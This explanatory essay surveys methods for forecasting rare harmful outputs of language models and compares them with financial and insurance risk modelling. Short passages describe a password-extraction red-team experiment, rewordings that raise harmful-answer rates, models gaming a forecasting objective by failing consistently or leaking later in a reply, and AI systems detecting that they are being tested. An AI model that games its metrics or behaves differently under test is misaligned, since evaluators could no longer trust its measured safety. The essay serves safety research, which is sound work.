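AI developers can add to the record by testing, but a test set may contain thousands or millions of queries, while a popular system receives billions. Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to bridge that gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Schwarzer and Niekum describe how it works in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026).

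The tester scores each test query by how close the system comes to failing on it. For a chatbot, the score can be −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the probability of a harmful answer. On that scale, the highest scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The tester fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to queries too rare to appear in the test. This method is a form of extreme value theory with the tail's shape parameter fixed at zero on the chosen scale.

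For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer and the tenth-worst has a one-in-a-million chance. A line through those two points gives the following forecast.

| One query in | Chance of a harmful answer to that query |
|---|---|
| 100 (in the test) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (in the test) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
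| 1 million | 42% |
| 10 million | 65% |

A tester who asked each query once would very probably see no harmful answer. Yet the forecast is that ten million queries would include one that the model answers harmfully more than half the time.

The method works only if the line stays straight far beyond the test and the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum checked the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

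They trace such errors to three sources. Random noise usually makes the forecast slightly too high. A bend in the tail can make it too high or too low. If a dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test, the forecast can be far too low, and fitting the line better won't help. This third source is the peso problem again, except that a tester who suspects what is missing can look for it.

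### Measuring a one-in-10,000 answer with 500 samples

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so the probability *p* is hard to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. For each model, they compared the most predictable answer with 10,000 random ones.

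| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, collected that version's answers, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

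weight = probability of the answer from the original model ÷ probability from the unsafe version

The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would answer harmfully. If half of 500 answers are harmful and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a tester who drew 500 ordinary samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer. In the experiments, the method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

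The estimates turned out to depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick anyone. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19%. They conclude that an estimate for a single query is a poor guide to how a model will behave in use, but that estimates for many queries can predict the worst case among new ones. If *F*(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, then for *n* new queries

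Pr[worst risk > τ] = 1 − *F*(τ)^*n*

To test this, they split 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to estimate *F*, and predicted the worst risk in the other 70% well. The test was fairly easy because rewordings of one request could fall on both sides of the split, and the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. A forecast for a public chatbot would have to extrapolate about a million times further.

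The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers usually lack, and a second AI system to judge which answers are harmful. The experiments covered single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering, but many of the larger risks involve agents that take a long series of actions.

### Training a model so that its failures are predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small group to represent the test and a large group to represent later use. They use the small group to forecast the worst scores in the large group, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

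A model could achieve this by performing badly in a consistent way. In an early version of one experiment, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a task's risk score.

In the main language experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none. The new training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training, although both lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid with rare traps. The new training was no better than ordinary training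 there (factors of 14 and 15) until the researchers also corrected the forecasts for their past errors.

Results on real prompts were weaker. The first attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. The largest model in the training experiments had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked over 8,000 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks.

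A bank can sell options and other holdings whose losses are hard to forecast, but it can't train the market to make extreme losses follow a more regular pattern, as an AI developer might try to do with a model's rare harms.

### Scenarios priced by underwriters

Tests cannot reveal a kind of disaster that nobody has thought to test for. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for imagining such disasters and estimating their cost. One group writes a detailed account of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate its yearly probability and the loss it would cause. An agency adds the results to its estimate for disasters that have already happened, publishes the total, and starts again with a new scenario.

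One proposed model for estimating losses from rare AI disasters is the American government's terrorism insurance programme. It has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta, an attack that has never happened, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. The AI version is meant to avoid what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that the worst event on record is the worst that can occur.

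If the disasters are separate and arrive at constant rates, the expected yearly loss is the sum of each one's probability times its loss. The figures in this table are invented.

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long failure at a major AI provider | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
| AI-assisted attack on power grids | 1 in 1,000 | $500 billion | $0.5 billion |
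| AI-assisted release of a pathogen | 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | $1.0 billion |

An analyst who used only past AI disasters would enter zero for all three probabilities. But the $1.6 billion total depends mostly on the last probability, which has the least evidence behind it. If that probability is one in 1,000, the total is $10.6 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who does not speculate will estimate a lower expected loss than one who does. The proof offers little support for the method because it compares the two analysts using the underwriters' own estimates. In an extension, the underwriters' errors cancel out on average. The model also requires a finite average loss, which a distribution with a very fat tail would not have.

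In the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly had to estimate losses, which they could do from the policies they had sold near the blast. They have no such basis for estimating the probability of an unprecedented attack. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's of London insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for controlling autonomous agents. Insurers may have selected the more careful customers, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. The nuclear insurers of the 1970s are a more encouraging precedent, though they were pricing plants made of parts that engineers had designed and could inspect.

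### Models of the whole path to harm

A harmful answer from an AI model leads to disaster only if somebody acts on it, obtains materials, avoids detection and gets past the target's defences. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that developers map such paths and estimate a probability for each step, as nuclear engineers have done since the 1970s. They argue that scores on tests of a model's abilities are only an input to this estimate. Where data are missing, experts give their own probabilities under a formal procedure that limits bias, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines them.

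Jackson and colleagues describe a method that starts from historical data on cyberattacks carried out without AI. Experts look at how well a model performs on a standard set of hacking tasks, then estimate how much it would raise the number of attackers and attempts, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. The method produces a range for yearly losses and identifies the steps where a defence would help most.

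Jackson and colleagues say that most current models treat the steps in an attack as independent. They think this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The error can be large. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 30% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.24% of the time. Now suppose that half of all attackers have a capable system and succeed at each step 55% of the time, while the rest succeed 5% of the time. The average for each step is still 30%, but the attack now succeeds 2.5% of the time, about ten times as often. Touzet and colleagues suggest using Bayesian networks, which represent how each event changes the probability of the next, or the copulas that banks used for pools of mortgages. But mortgage analysts got the inputs to their copulas wrong even though they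 had far more data than anyone has on AI.

Jackson and colleagues drew their list of open problems partly from a workshop with 22 experts. Some of the experts thought many current estimates might be only lower bounds, since each risk model covers just a few of a very large number of scenarios. A developer can use a lower bound to decide which defence to build first, but not to establish that a system is safe enough to release. Adding detail to a model doesn't solve the problem when data are scarce, because ten uncertain quantities already have 45 pairwise correlations. Some teams now use language models in place of human experts, which is cheap but partly circular when the question is how dangerous language models are.

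The paper also recommends building several models with different assumptions, and says that agreement between them should raise confidence. But the models may agree only because they rely on the same experts and published tests, just as VaR models may agree because they were fitted to the same calm years. Agreement about which of two defences is better is probably more trustworthy than agreement about the size of the risk.

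Touzet and colleagues compare AI with five other fields, including finance, and find that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They think AI developers will struggle to give such guarantees while nobody can fully explain how the systems work. They also cite finance as a sector where risk modelling has reduced risk. Risk modelling has reduced some ordinary trading losses, but it was also used to create the AAA-rated mortgage tranches involved in the 2008 crisis.

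### Repeatable tests, but no past crisis

AI developers can test repeatedly for rare failures, which gives them an advantage over banks and over funds such as LTCM, which went through August 1998 only once. A developer can ask a model the same question 10,000 times, reword it, build an unsafe copy and correct the fault before release. If the danger lies mainly in the model's own behaviour, these tests can provide evidence about rare failures much faster than waiting for them to happen.

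The advantage shrinks as more of the danger comes from outside the model. Users find new purposes for it, attackers learn from failed attempts, and agents from different companies interact. These reactions resemble a market's. Testing one model at a time would miss them, much as each fund's risk estimate in August 2007 failed to account for other funds with the same trades. Thousands of firms that run agents on the same model might also respond to an unusual event in the same way.

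Tests can lose their value once the results matter, as Barr warned about bank stress tests. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried about developers tuning systems to pass known tests, and about AI systems that can tell when they are being tested. The second problem has no counterpart in market data, because backtesting a model on prices does not change them.

The lack of a past crisis is the larger disadvantage. Regulators can base bank capital rules on data from a terrible year, but for AI the nearest substitutes are disasters of other kinds. Trout and colleagues use the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which cost the United States tens of billions of dollars; the attacks of 11 September 2001, at about $150 billion; and the COVID-19 pandemic, at about $20 trillion. These cases help estimate how large a loss could be, as older exchange rates did for the Swiss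 franc, but they provide almost no information about how often AI would cause one.

A developer or insurer can take some precautions without knowing how often AI disasters will occur. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and restricted access at first so that defenders could repair their systems. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Both measures work like the exposure limits that Taleb recommended to banks. However, the exclusion leaves the insurer's customers with the loss, and restricted access gives defenders time only until the developer releases the model more widely or a competitor builds a similar one.
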